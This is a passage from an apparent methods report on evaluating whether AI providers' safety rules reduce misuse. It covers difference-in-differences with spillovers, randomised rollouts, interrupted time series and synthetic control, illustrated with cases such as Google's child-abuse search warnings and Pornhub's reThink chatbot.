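On 4 October 2021, a faulty maintenance command took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet and Dominik Rehse measure what people did instead in a chapter of Valet's dissertation, *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (2026). Software on the devices of 11,864 people in the United States and 2,420 in Spain recorded the apps and websites they used. Every Meta user lost access at once, which left no comparison group, so the study compares people's behavior during the outage with their own behavior at the same times of day and week in the surrounding weeks.

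In Spain, people spent about 0.63 more minutes on other services for each minute of Meta use they lost, and spent the remaining 0.37 minutes off their devices. In the United States, people's use of other services fell by about 0.3 minutes per lost minute, perhaps because Meta's notifications normally drew them to their phones. Displacement can therefore differ greatly between countries even when they lose the same services on the same day.

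Substitution also depended on whether people already used an alternative. Americans who had used another social network in the previous four weeks spent 0.078 more minutes on such networks for each minute lost, compared with 0.005 for those who had not. In Spain the figures were 0.135 and 0.001.

Some of the change lasted. Over the next four weeks, Meta's share of device time fell by 2.6 percentage points more among the heaviest American users than among the lightest. In Spain, the difference was 2.9 points. A former employee's testimony against Meta the day after the outage may have contributed, although Valet finds no larger effect among people who read a lot of news.

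We can't infer from these rates how much misuse a safety rule would displace. People expected Meta to return within hours, whereas a rule may be permanent, and someone planning a fraud may try harder to find an alternative than someone who wants to look at photos. But existing accounts probably matter for AI services too, since switching is easier for people who already have an account elsewhere.

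Many AI users use more than one chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that only about half of adults use any chatbot, so the average user uses more than two. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found an average of 2.83 among 170 users, of whom 17.6% used only one, but its sample was unusually interested in technology.

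Using a second chatbot doesn't necessarily mean using the first one less. Apptopia (2026), a company that sells data on app use, compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded another chatbot. ChatGPT users spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT after downloading Claude, but in every other pairing, time in the original app rose. Switching may be easier for businesses. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) shows that four popular apps on OpenRouter each used several models, so their developers could easily send a refused request to a different one.

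Outages of AI services give some evidence of what happens when people lose access. *AIDA* (2026) studied people who run automated cryptocurrency trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI services, the number of operators releasing new programs fell to about two thirds of its usual level. Three days later, it was 23% above that usual level. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal. Some operators apparently waited for the service to return, which they couldn't do under a permanent rule.

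Such a test works only if the alternatives are available. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. Someone who left one service that morning might have found another down too, so data from that day would understate how readily people switch.

### Users who appear to change country

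Comparisons between countries have a further weakness, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, then faded over the next three. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) puts the average rise in its search measure at 20.6 percentage points over that week. Searches don't show how many people got around the block, but the study also found more Italians using bridges to Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

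*Beyond Code* (2025), which used the ban to study software developers' productivity, notes that such workarounds can weaken a difference-in-differences estimate, because some developers counted as Italian still had ChatGPT. In usage logs, workarounds can instead inflate the estimate. If the provider assigns conversations to countries by internet address, an Italian using a German VPN server moves from the treated group to the comparison group.

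In the earlier invented example, where 2 of the 6 cases move, assigning users by internet address gives an estimate of −8. Assigning them by the billing country recorded before the rule puts those 2 cases back in the treated group. The treated rate then falls by 4, the comparison rate stays level, and the estimate is −4, the correct net effect.

### Linking accounts

The same approach works when people move between account types. If the provider can link a new business account to a consumer account that existed before the rule, it can count the business account's misuse in the consumer group and estimate the net effect. If it leaves that misuse out of both groups, the estimate is −6, the fall in misuse on consumer accounts. Both estimates are useful if the provider says which one it is reporting.

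The links will be incomplete, because people who evade bans try to hide the connection between their accounts. If the provider finds only one of the two displaced cases and returns it to the consumer group, the estimate is −5 − 1 = −6 instead of −4. Some consumers also open business accounts for ordinary reasons, so the provider should compare the number of linked accounts that misuse the service with the number in the previous autumn, before the new rule.

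### Nearby and distant comparison groups

Another approach is to compare the treated group only with users whom the policy is unlikely to have affected. Butts divides comparison units into those close to a treated unit and those farther away, where distance can be geographic, economic or social. For the invented provider, a small-business plan that anyone can buy online is close to a consumer account, while a contract that takes weeks to negotiate is far from one.

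Suppose half of business traffic comes from small-business plans and half from negotiated contracts. After the rule starts, the misuse rate falls by 6 on consumer accounts, rises by 4 on small-business plans, and stays level on negotiated contracts. The average business change is +2, so the ordinary estimate is −6 − 2 = −8. Using only negotiated contracts as the comparison group gives −6 − 0 = −6, the correct effect on consumers. The 4-point difference between the two kinds of business account estimates the spillover onto small-business plans. In a regression, the analyst can include all the accounts and add a separate term for small-business plans after the rule starts.

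Counting too few accounts as nearby leaves some of the bias, while counting too many makes the estimate noisy because few distant accounts remain. Butts suggests dividing the nearby units into several rings by distance. In simulated data, a single ring of 60 miles gave an average spillover of about 0.6, even though the effect was 1 or more within 15 miles and zero beyond 45.

Distant groups may also be less similar to the treated group. Butts discusses two studies of US Empowerment Zones, which offered businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with mostly distant areas whose applications had been rejected, and found significant reductions in poverty. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Benefits that spilled over into neighbouring streets could explain the difference, but so could different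 trends in the distant areas. Large companies with negotiated contracts differ from consumers in many ways, so the provider would have to repeat the event study with the distant accounts alone.

This method requires some units to be beyond the policy's reach, and none are if everyone hears about the crackdown. The provider may still be able to measure the effect of publicity if it announces the rule several weeks before enforcing it. A sudden fall in business misuse on the day of the announcement would suggest deterrence, since the rule would not yet be blocking anyone.

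### Applying the rule to whole clusters

A provider that hasn't yet introduced a rule can plan for spillovers by applying it to whole clusters of users who might otherwise switch or influence each other. For example, it could apply the rule to every employee of a business, so that a blocked employee can't ask a colleague to send the same request.

Butts describes studies that compare partly treated clusters with completely untreated ones. The invented provider could introduce the consumer rule in some countries and leave others under the old rule. If business misuse rises by 2 in the first set of countries relative to the second, that rise is the spillover. If consumer misuse falls by 6 relative to consumers in the second set, and consumer and business traffic are equal, the net fall is 4. This design allows the rule to affect business accounts in the countries that have it, but the rule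 must not affect misuse in the others. That condition can fail when people use VPNs. The estimate may also be imprecise if there are few countries.

### Measuring misuse across products and providers

The provider should also add up misuse across all its products. If consumer misuse falls by 600 conversations a month and business misuse rises by 200, the total falls by 400. The total accounts for moves between products even when the provider can't link the accounts. This would matter in a case like Grok's, where people blocked on X could turn to the separate app. But a company-wide total has no comparison group inside the company, so it again allows only a before-and-after comparison. The provider can avoid this problem by adding up misuse by country and comparing countries with and without the rule.

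Measuring misuse that moves to another company's service requires outside data, such as browsing panels that follow the same people across services. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), for example, examines which other websites households visit in the fifteen minutes before and after using ChatGPT. But a record of website visits doesn't show whether a conversation was misuse, and people planning serious misuse are unlikely to join a panel that tracks them. Such data are better for studying how ordinary users react to a rule that blocks too much.

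Providers could share weekly counts of misuse without sharing conversations, but they would need to use the same written definition of misuse and correct separately for each classifier's errors. Total counts may also be too crude to reveal displacement. If a rule sends 200 misuse conversations a month to a competitor that already has 50,000 a month, the competitor's count rises by 0.4%, which ordinary variation would easily hide. If accounts less than a month old normally produce 1,000 of those conversations, and the displaced users all open new accounts, the count for new accounts rises by 20%. Separate counts for new accounts would therefore make displacement much easier to detect, though they would miss displaced users who already had an account with the competitor.

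## A worked case: Google's 2025 change to its search warnings

*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to test whether a new warning message changed how people misused the search engine. The data are search logs, not AI conversations, but the method and most of the difficulties are the same. Three of the authors work at Google. Several others work for organisations that treat or advise people at risk of offending, and the new message recommends some of these organisations.

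### The new message and the study design

Since 2013, Google has shown a warning above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the warning appeared for about 20 million queries a month, some of them from people only looking for news. In most countries, the old message was mainly about how to report illegal material. On 12 February 2025, Google replaced it in eleven countries with one that stressed the consequences of seeking the material and, where possible, linked to confidential therapeutic help.

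The main analysis covered nine of these countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. Umbach and colleagues left out the United Kingdom, where the old message already linked to a helpline, and South Korea, where Google had found no suitable service to recommend. The comparison group was Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google filtered the results but never showed a message. These five countries resembled the other nine in internet access, Google's market share, relevant laws and the availability of treatment.

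The treated countries already had a warning, so the study measures only the effect of replacing it. It also can't separate the effect of the new wording from that of the new layout and links. Ten other countries received smaller changes to the wording on 24 February, which might have isolated the effect of wording, but the researchers found no suitable comparison group for them.

The data come from a random 10% of search sessions with at least one query that Google's classifier labelled as seeking abuse material, plus extra sessions from places with few such sessions. A session is a mostly continuous run of searches that can last from a few minutes to a day. The sample runs from 17 January to 20 May 2025, covering a little over three weeks before the change and 14 weeks after it. The outcome, which we call the repeat rate, is the share of these sessions in which the user made another such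 query after the first.

| Comparison | Treated sessions | Comparison sessions | Test of earlier trends | Change in repeat rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine treated countries and five comparison countries | 696,653 | 371,673 | p = 0.33 | −3.8 points (−5.0 to −2.6) |
| European countries only | 338,755 | 371,673 | p = 0.33 | −5.6 points (−6.9 to −4.3) |
| Languages with and without the new message, in five treated countries | 436,525 | 395,532 | p < 0.05 | No estimate |

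The paper does not give the repeat rates, so it's hard to tell how large the 3.8-point fall is in relative terms. It cites an earlier study of Pornhub, where 18% of users who saw a warning searched for such material again in the same session. If Google's repeat rate had also been 18% before the change, the new message would have cut it by about a fifth, or by less than a tenth if the rate had been 50%.

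The researchers also measured interest in treatment. Users clicked a helpline link in 0.73% of treated sessions, or about 5,000 sessions in the sample. In the United Kingdom, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. Helplines in five countries recorded an immediate rise in website visits.

These results have no comparison group, so growth that began before the change could be mistaken for its effect. The French helpline's website averaged 70 visitors a week in the first six weeks of 2025 and 179 a week from the week after the launch. But the weekly number had already tripled, from 32 to 96, by the fifth week of the year, before Google changed anything.

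### Three weeks of history

Google's retention policy limited the researchers to the previous 90 days of data. They chose the comparison countries on 17 April, so their data went back only to 17 January. If they had chosen the countries by launch day, they could have started in mid-November and had about 13 weeks of data from before the launch.

Even then, they would have had no data from the previous spring, which a triple difference requires. Google could have prepared for one without keeping anyone's searches by storing two weekly totals for each country: the number of sessions with at least one such query and the number with a repeat. AI logs under zero data retention cover even less history.

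Seasonal differences are plausible here. For example, schools in Australia and New Zealand return from summer holidays in late January and early February, during the short period before the launch. The European analysis leaves out both countries and finds a larger fall, so their school calendars can't explain the fall. Differences in winter and Easter holidays within Europe could still matter.

The test of earlier trends found no significant difference, but three full weeks contain only two week-to-week changes, and a test with so little data can easily miss a drift that matters. Suppose the gap between the groups was already falling by 0.5 points a week and the new message had no effect. The gap would have fallen by only 1 point over the three weeks before the launch, but its average over the 14 weeks after the launch would be about 3.8 points below its level in the last week before the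 launch.

The timing is mixed evidence that the message caused the fall. The fall became statistically significant only about two weeks after the launch. People see the message straight after their first query, so it should affect the rest of the session from the first day, and with about 60,000 sessions a week, an immediate fall of 3.8 points would have been easy to detect. Perhaps people had to see the message several times before it influenced them, but a drift would also start slowly. But the effect seemed to stabilise after seven weeks, whereas a steady drift would have continued.

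The calculation also depends heavily on one week. The researchers used `did`, a package for the statistical software R. *Treatment Effects with Multiple Periods and Groups* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2026), the package's manual, explains that `did` measures each later effect from the last period before the change. In this weekly data, that period is 5–11 February. If the repeat rate in either group was unusual that week, all 14 later estimates would be wrong by the same amount.

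### One usable comparison group

The main analysis and the European analysis use the same five comparison countries. Anything that disturbed those countries would affect both estimates, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the comparison group is sound.

The remaining analysis could have tested this. It compared people who used Google in a language that had the new message to people in the same countries who used another language, such as Spanish speakers in the United States. Both groups had the same national news and public holidays. But their earlier trends differed significantly, and the researchers stopped the analysis. This was reasonable, but it left the study without a result from any other comparison group. They could instead have published the estimate with the bounds that Rambachan and Roth recommend.

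The estimated effects in the two regions also differ more than the published figures suggest, because the overall figure includes Europe. About 49% of the treated sessions came from Europe. If every session counts equally, a fall of 5.6 points there and 3.8 points overall implies a fall of about 2 points in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The message may have worked better in Europe, or the five comparison countries may be a poor guide to what would have happened without the message in one of the two regions.

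The comparison countries were chosen nine weeks after the launch, when much of the outcome data already existed. The selection criteria don't involve the repeat rate, which makes a biased choice less likely. Still, choosing and registering the countries before the launch would have removed the doubt and given the study its longer history.

### News in Denmark and Austria

The estimated effect was unusual in the fifth and sixth weeks after the launch, and Umbach and colleagues traced this to two news stories that began on 21 March. In Denmark, a former politician faced a criminal case over child sexual abuse material, and four of the five fastest-rising Google searches there that week were about the case. In Austria, police acted against self-described "pedo-hunters" who had attacked gay men.

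Curious people probably made one search that the classifier flagged and then stopped. In an invented example, a comparison country normally has 10,000 flagged sessions a week, and 3,000 of them contain a repeat query, a rate of 30%. A news story adds 2,000 sessions with a single query each. The repeat rate drops to 3,000 / 12,000 = 25%, although the people seeking abuse material have not changed their behaviour. If the new message lowers the repeat rate in the treated group from 30% to 26%, difference-in-differences gives −4 − (−5) = +1 percentage point, and the message seems to have slightly raised the repeat rate.

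The news therefore probably hid part of the effect, as the researchers say. However, they found these stories while explaining an odd result. A similar story in a treated country would lower the treated rate and make the message look more effective, so an analyst would have less reason to investigate it. A fair check would cover major news in all 14 countries and every week. Publishing the number of repeat sessions beside the rate would also help, because that number stays at 3,000 in the example.

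### How certain is the 3.8-point fall?

The 95% interval is based on a standard error of 0.6 points. The paper does not say whether this standard error accounts for shocks that affect a whole country, such as the Danish news story. According to its manual, the software package clusters errors by a variable such as country only if the analyst specifies one.

If the sessions were independent and spread evenly over the weeks, the standard error would be at most about 0.4 points. The published figure is somewhat larger, which could be because sampling was uneven or because the calculation allowed for shared shocks, but the paper gives too little detail to tell.

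The study has more than a million sessions but only 14 countries. The usual statistical approximations can be poor when a group contains few units, according to R-universe's *Getting Started with the did Package*. A simple check would be Lee's t-test, comparing the changes in the nine treated countries with those in the other five. If the average difference is still 3.8 points when each country counts equally, the width of its confidence interval depends on how much the changes vary among countries within each group.

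| Standard deviation of the changes across countries (hypothetical) | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|
| 1 point | −5.0 to −2.6 |
| 2 points | −6.2 to −1.4 |
| 4 points | −8.7 to +1.1 |

The fall would remain statistically significant if the standard deviation was below about 3.1 points. Google could show whether it was by publishing the 14 changes, which would reveal nothing about individual users.

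### Searches outside the sample

The repeat rate covers only sessions that already contain one flagged query. It can't measure whether the new message stopped people from starting such a session, for instance because they remembered the warning from an earlier visit.

This can even make a successful message look harmful. In another invented example, a country has 1,000 flagged sessions a week, of which 300 contain a repeat. If the new message stops 100 people who would have searched once from searching at all, the repeat rate rises from 30% to 300 / 900 = 33%, even though there is less searching for abuse material. If it instead keeps away 100 people who would have searched repeatedly, the rate falls to 200 / 900 = 22%. The rate falls by the same amount whether those people stopped searching or moved to another search engine.

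The number of flagged sessions per 100,000 sessions of any kind would be closer to the misuse rate. It would account for people who never start a flagged session, but it would be even more sensitive to news stories, so Google would need to report both measures.

Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure displacement. Google's logs don't distinguish someone who ends a session because of the warning from someone who leaves to open Tor. The researchers also didn't follow people from one session to the next, so some may have resumed searching the following day. Others may have reworded their queries until the classifier missed them, which would also lower the repeat rate.

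The researchers argue that virtual private networks (VPNs) make their estimate conservative, because some people in treated countries appear to be elsewhere and never see the message. That argument is reasonable if people use VPNs equally often before and after the change. But if the new message prompts persistent searchers to connect through Norway, the estimate exaggerates the effect. The message doesn't block anything, so it probably gives people less reason to do this than a ban would.

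The study is good evidence that repeat searching fell relative to the comparison countries, but weaker evidence that the message caused the whole fall. The researchers recommend that companies introduce future warnings in a way that allows a randomised trial.

### What AI providers have published

A limited search in early December 2026 found no published difference-in-differences study in which an AI provider measured misuse in its own logs. Providers may well run such studies internally, but they mostly publish counts, individual cases and trends without a comparison group. In a September report on threats, Anthropic (2026) describes cases such as a network of fake dating apps that defrauded users. In separate research, Anthropic found that potentially disempowering conversations, in which AI might undermine a person's judgment or agency, were becoming more common. That trend comes from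 a provider's own logs, but it concerns an outcome other than misuse and does not test a policy change.

Outside researchers have mostly had to work with public data. Fontana and colleagues could estimate misuse of Grok because its replies on X are visible to anyone. Corpus and colleagues used a suitable design to study Change.org, but they measured petitions instead of misuse. *Monet* (2026) uses public model-sharing sites to track image-generation models tailored for harmful uses. After Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, many such models appeared on CivArchive, a less moderated site. The number of new ones on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is a before-and-after comparison of models available for download, so it doesn't show how often people used them.

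Access to private logs has begun to widen. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May, which it believes was the first public research of this kind on an AI company's own data (Anthropic, 2026). None of the projects tests a safety rule. The closest in design to such a test is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare coding work before and after the release.

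The same arrangement would need changes before anyone could use it to study misuse. Claude sorted the conversations into categories, and the researchers saw only the categories and their percentages, so they couldn't check a sample by hand. They first tested their questions on the public WildChat collection, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These categories made up less than 5% of each study, but they could be especially informative after a provider tightens a rule.

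*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027. OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no baseline for that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

In the same announcement, on 30 October, OpenAI said ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems. Two other changes make it harder to measure this rule's effect using difference-in-differences with adults as the comparison group. OpenAI also announced limits on details of past mass attacks for users of all ages, and it had strengthened the system that predicts users' ages, which can move accounts from one group to the other.

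## When another design is better

A provider can run a randomised trial, as Google's researchers recommend, only before everyone has the new rule. If the rule reached everyone at once, the provider has no comparison group and must rely on its past misuse rates. If many countries or products remain under the old rule, the provider can combine them into a closer match for the treated group.

### Randomised rollouts

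Suppose the invented provider had applied the rule to a random half of its consumer accounts on 1 September and to the rest on 1 November. School terms, new models and news stories would affect both groups equally, apart from chance. The effect would be the first group's misuse rate in September and October minus the second group's. This calculation doesn't require parallel trends or data from 2025.

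A randomised trial would also need far fewer conversations. The seasonally corrected study needed more than a billion to detect a fall of 3.7%, whereas a randomised trial would need about 25 million in each half because it compares two rates instead of eight. Both figures assume that conversations are independent. Shocks that affect all consumers would also cancel out in a randomised trial.

The ethical objection is that the provider would be withholding a safeguard it believes in. If the rule prevents 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, delaying it for 25 million conversations allows about 425 more cases of misuse. That may be acceptable for spam but not for help with biological weapons.

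One reply is that companies often phase in changes anyway. Google, for example, changed its search warnings in two waves, twelve days apart. If a provider can't introduce a rule everywhere at once, or wants to check it for mistakes first, introducing it in a random order leaves no more people unprotected than any other order. This reply doesn't work if the provider could safely apply the rule to everyone at once and delays it only for the trial.

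Researchers can sometimes test a safeguard on less harmful behaviour. Umbach and colleagues describe randomised experiments in which Jeremy Prichard and colleagues showed warnings on decoy websites. For ethical reasons, Prichard's team used "barely legal" material as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material. The warnings dissuaded some men from entering, but people looking for illegal material might respond differently.

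Spillovers can still occur when accounts are randomised. A blocked user can open or borrow an account that doesn't have the rule yet, which exaggerates the rule's effect. Abadie (2021), in *Synthetic Controls*, notes that even in experiments, interventions on small units may be infeasible because of fairness or ineffective because of interference (spillovers). The trial also can't show what blocked users will do once every account has the rule and switching accounts no longer helps.

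Randomising whole regions makes switching harder but leaves few units to compare. There are only 20 ways to choose three regions out of six, so a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 2/20, or 10%. With four regions out of eight, the minimum is 2/70, about 3%. With so few regions, the two groups may also differ a lot by chance, so the analyst should subtract each region's earlier misuse rate from its later one. This is still difference-in-differences, but there is better reason to believe in parallel trends because rising misuse didn't determine which regions got the rule early.

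### A randomised trial on Reddit

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking with an AI chatbot would change the behaviour of people who post toxic comments. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited 7,393 users who had just had a toxic comment removed. Of the 893 who agreed, they randomly assigned 553 to talk with a chatbot and 340 to a comparison group that did not.

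The first chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. About 29% of these conversations contained hostility and 12% contained some self-reflection. After the researchers switched to general questions about online behaviour, hostility fell to 11% and self-reflection rose to 34%. Some people expressed remorse or promised to change.

In the four weeks after the removal, the chatbot and comparison groups did not differ significantly in toxicity, number of comments, further removals or, in the second wave, account suspensions. A study that measured only what people told the chatbot would have produced much more encouraging results.

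The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. In the second wave, the 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' effect on the chance of another removal ran from −8.0 to +8.5 percentage points, against a baseline of about 58%. In the first wave it ran from −13 to +8 points, against about 70%. The results also cover only the 12% of invited users who agreed to take part.

In the first wave, people who never talked to a chatbot also commented significantly less in the community after their comment was removed. Without this comparison group, Foote and colleagues might have attributed the decline to the chatbots.

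### Interrupted time series

When a rule reaches everyone at once, an analyst can extend the earlier trend and measure how far the misuse rate departs from it. This design is called an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard model, which in the terms used here is

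rate = a + b × t + c × after + d × t × after

Here t is the number of months since the rule began, negative for earlier months, and "after" is 1 once the rule applies and 0 before. The coefficient a is the level the old trend predicts for the start date, and b is the slope of that trend. The rule's effects are c, an immediate change in level, and d, a change in slope.

Suppose another invented service has a misuse rate that rises by 1 point a month and would reach 50 on the day a rule starts. The rule lowers the rate by 6 at once and the slope by 0.5, so c = −6 and d = −0.5. Three months later, the rate would have been 53 under the old trend, but it is actually 53 − 6 − 1.5 = 45.5, so the effect is −7.5.

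*The performance of interrupted time series designs* recommends counting time from the intervention. If the analyst instead counted from the start of the data, 24 months before the rule, the same rates would give c = +6, and a careless reader would conclude that the rule had immediately raised misuse. But c would then describe the new line extended back to the first month, before the rule existed.

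The analyst should decide in advance whether to expect a jump, a change in slope or both. A filter that blocks requests should cause a jump, while earlier bans might cause a gradual decline. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that choosing the shape after seeing the results makes it easier to mistake chance variation for an effect.

One example is a study of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The study used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, and estimated that they fell by 11% after the ban. Adjusting for the season barely changed the estimate. However, a new diagnostic test had been spreading through Italy since 2000 and could also have affected the number of recorded cases.

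Without a comparison group, seasonality and simultaneous events are a greater danger than in difference-in-differences, because the analyst has to model everything else that affects the rate. If the main example had no business accounts, the provider could still subtract the consumers' fall of 4 points in autumn 2025 from their fall of 6 in 2026. But the estimate would be −2 instead of −3, because the provider could not see the extra rise of 1 point that the business accounts showed in 2026. If a new model came out on the same day as the rule, the analyst could not separate their effects.

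Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest three remedies: adding a comparison group, introducing the policy in different places at different times, or withdrawing it to see whether the effect reverses. Withdrawing a working safeguard raises the same ethical objection as delaying one.

### Warnings and a chatbot on Pornhub

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, introduced, withdrew and restored a safeguard. Since February 2021, Pornhub's UK site has shown a warning to people whose searches suggest they want child sexual abuse material. On 11 March 2022, Aylo added reThink, a chatbot with prewritten answers that refers people to a confidential helpline. It turned the chatbot off on 6 July 2023 and on again on 3 August.

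In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found a significant downward trend in the share of searches that triggered a warning, and concluded that the warning and chatbot had reduced such searches. The data begin in July 2021, when the warning was already in place, so they can't show what effect the warning itself had.

The data also have a gap from mid-January to 8 March 2022, which leaves only three days of data immediately before the chatbot's launch. The evaluators fitted one straight line to the whole period and compared averages, instead of fitting the model with level and slope terms.

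| July | Chatbot | Searches triggering a warning, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not yet introduced | 101 |
| 2022 | On | 80 |
| 2023 | Off | 88 |

Comparing the same month across years removes a regular seasonal pattern but not a trend. *RITS*, a paper on software for interrupted time series, warns that simple before-and-after comparisons of averages don't account for existing trends. If the rate was falling steadily for other reasons, then without the chatbot it would have been about 94 in July 2022, halfway between 101 and 88. The chatbot's effect would then be about −14 instead of −21.

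Even that estimate is doubtful. Aylo changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023, so the first and last July differ in wording as well as date. After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the rate was not significantly different from the rate in the period with only the warning. If the chatbot was effective, the rate should have been lower, unless something else had raised it. Scanlan and colleagues caution that the periods after July 2023 were short.

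The 18% repeat rate that Google's researchers cite comes from this evaluation. The other 82% of sessions had only one warning, which the evaluators interpret as a sign that people stopped. But nobody knows how many would have made only one such search without a warning, and some may have continued on another site. The evidence on referrals is more direct. The chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the helpline's website. The partners' counts of how often it appeared range from 2.2 to 2.8 million, so even by the lowest count, fewer than one display in a thousand led to a request.

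### Synthetic control

Synthetic control is useful when one country or product gets a rule and many others don't. The analyst looks for a weighted average of the untreated groups that matches the treated group's history. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. After the rule begins, the same weighted average estimates what would have happened without the rule.

| Invented example: misuse per 100,000 conversations | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 (after the rule) | Weight |
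|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 40 | 46 | 43 | 41 | |
| Country A | 30 | 42 | 36 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 0.5 |
| Country C | 60 | 48 | 57 | 49 | 0 |
| Synthetic control | 40 | 46 | 43 | 46 | |

The estimated effect is 41 − 46 = −5. Ordinary difference-in-differences with equal weights gives only −2, because it includes Country C, whose rate tends to fall when the treated country's rises.

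Three months of history would be far too short in practice. A country with 100,000 conversations a month has only about 50 misuse cases, so chance alone moves its monthly rate by about 14%. With dozens of such countries, some mixture will match a short history by chance and then diverge. A longer history makes this less likely. It must cover at least a full year to show whether the mixture has the same seasonal pattern. The study of deepfake forums by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had just under six months of data before the House vote. A provider can also calculate and publish the weights before the rule starts.

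The method fails if the treated country has a higher misuse rate than all the others, since no weighted average of their rates can be that high. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) solves this by requiring the weighted average to move in parallel with the treated country's rate instead of matching its level. Suppose the treated country's rates were all 30 points higher, at 70, 76 and 73 before the rule and 71 after it. With the same weights, the treated country's rate is always 30 points above the weighted average before the rule, so its expected rate after the rule is 46 + 30 = 76 and the effect is again 71 − 76 = −5.

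Synthetic difference-in-differences also weights the earlier periods, favouring those that best predict the later rates in the untreated groups. For a rule that starts in September, these might be earlier autumns rather than the summer just before it. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, a 2023 survey, describes the method as a regression that combines synthetic control's weights with the separate level that difference-in-differences gives each group.

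The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal. Arkhangelsky and colleagues reanalysed the California tobacco programme that Lee studied, using 19 years of earlier data. Difference-in-differences gives a fall of 27.4 packs of cigarettes per person a year, synthetic control 19.8, and the combined method 13.4. They consider the first figure an overestimate because trends differed before the programme. The combined estimate has a standard error of 7.6, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −28 to +1.5. Even with this long record, there is some doubt about whether the programme reduced sales.

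For a provider, the choice depends mainly on who is still under the old rule and how far back its records go.

| Situation | Design | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout still to come | Randomised order, by account or region | A record of who got the rule and when, and misuse rates for both groups | Blocked users may switch accounts; a trial with few regions is imprecise |
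| One untreated group | Difference-in-differences with seasonal correction | Rates for both groups before and after the rule, and for the same months of an earlier year | An event that affects only one group looks like an effect of the rule |
| Many untreated groups | Synthetic control or synthetic difference-in-differences | A long series for every group, preferably several years | The weights may fit chance variation |
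| No untreated group | Interrupted time series | Many periods before and after the rule, preferably covering several years, and the dates of other changes | Any event at the same time looks like an effect of the rule |
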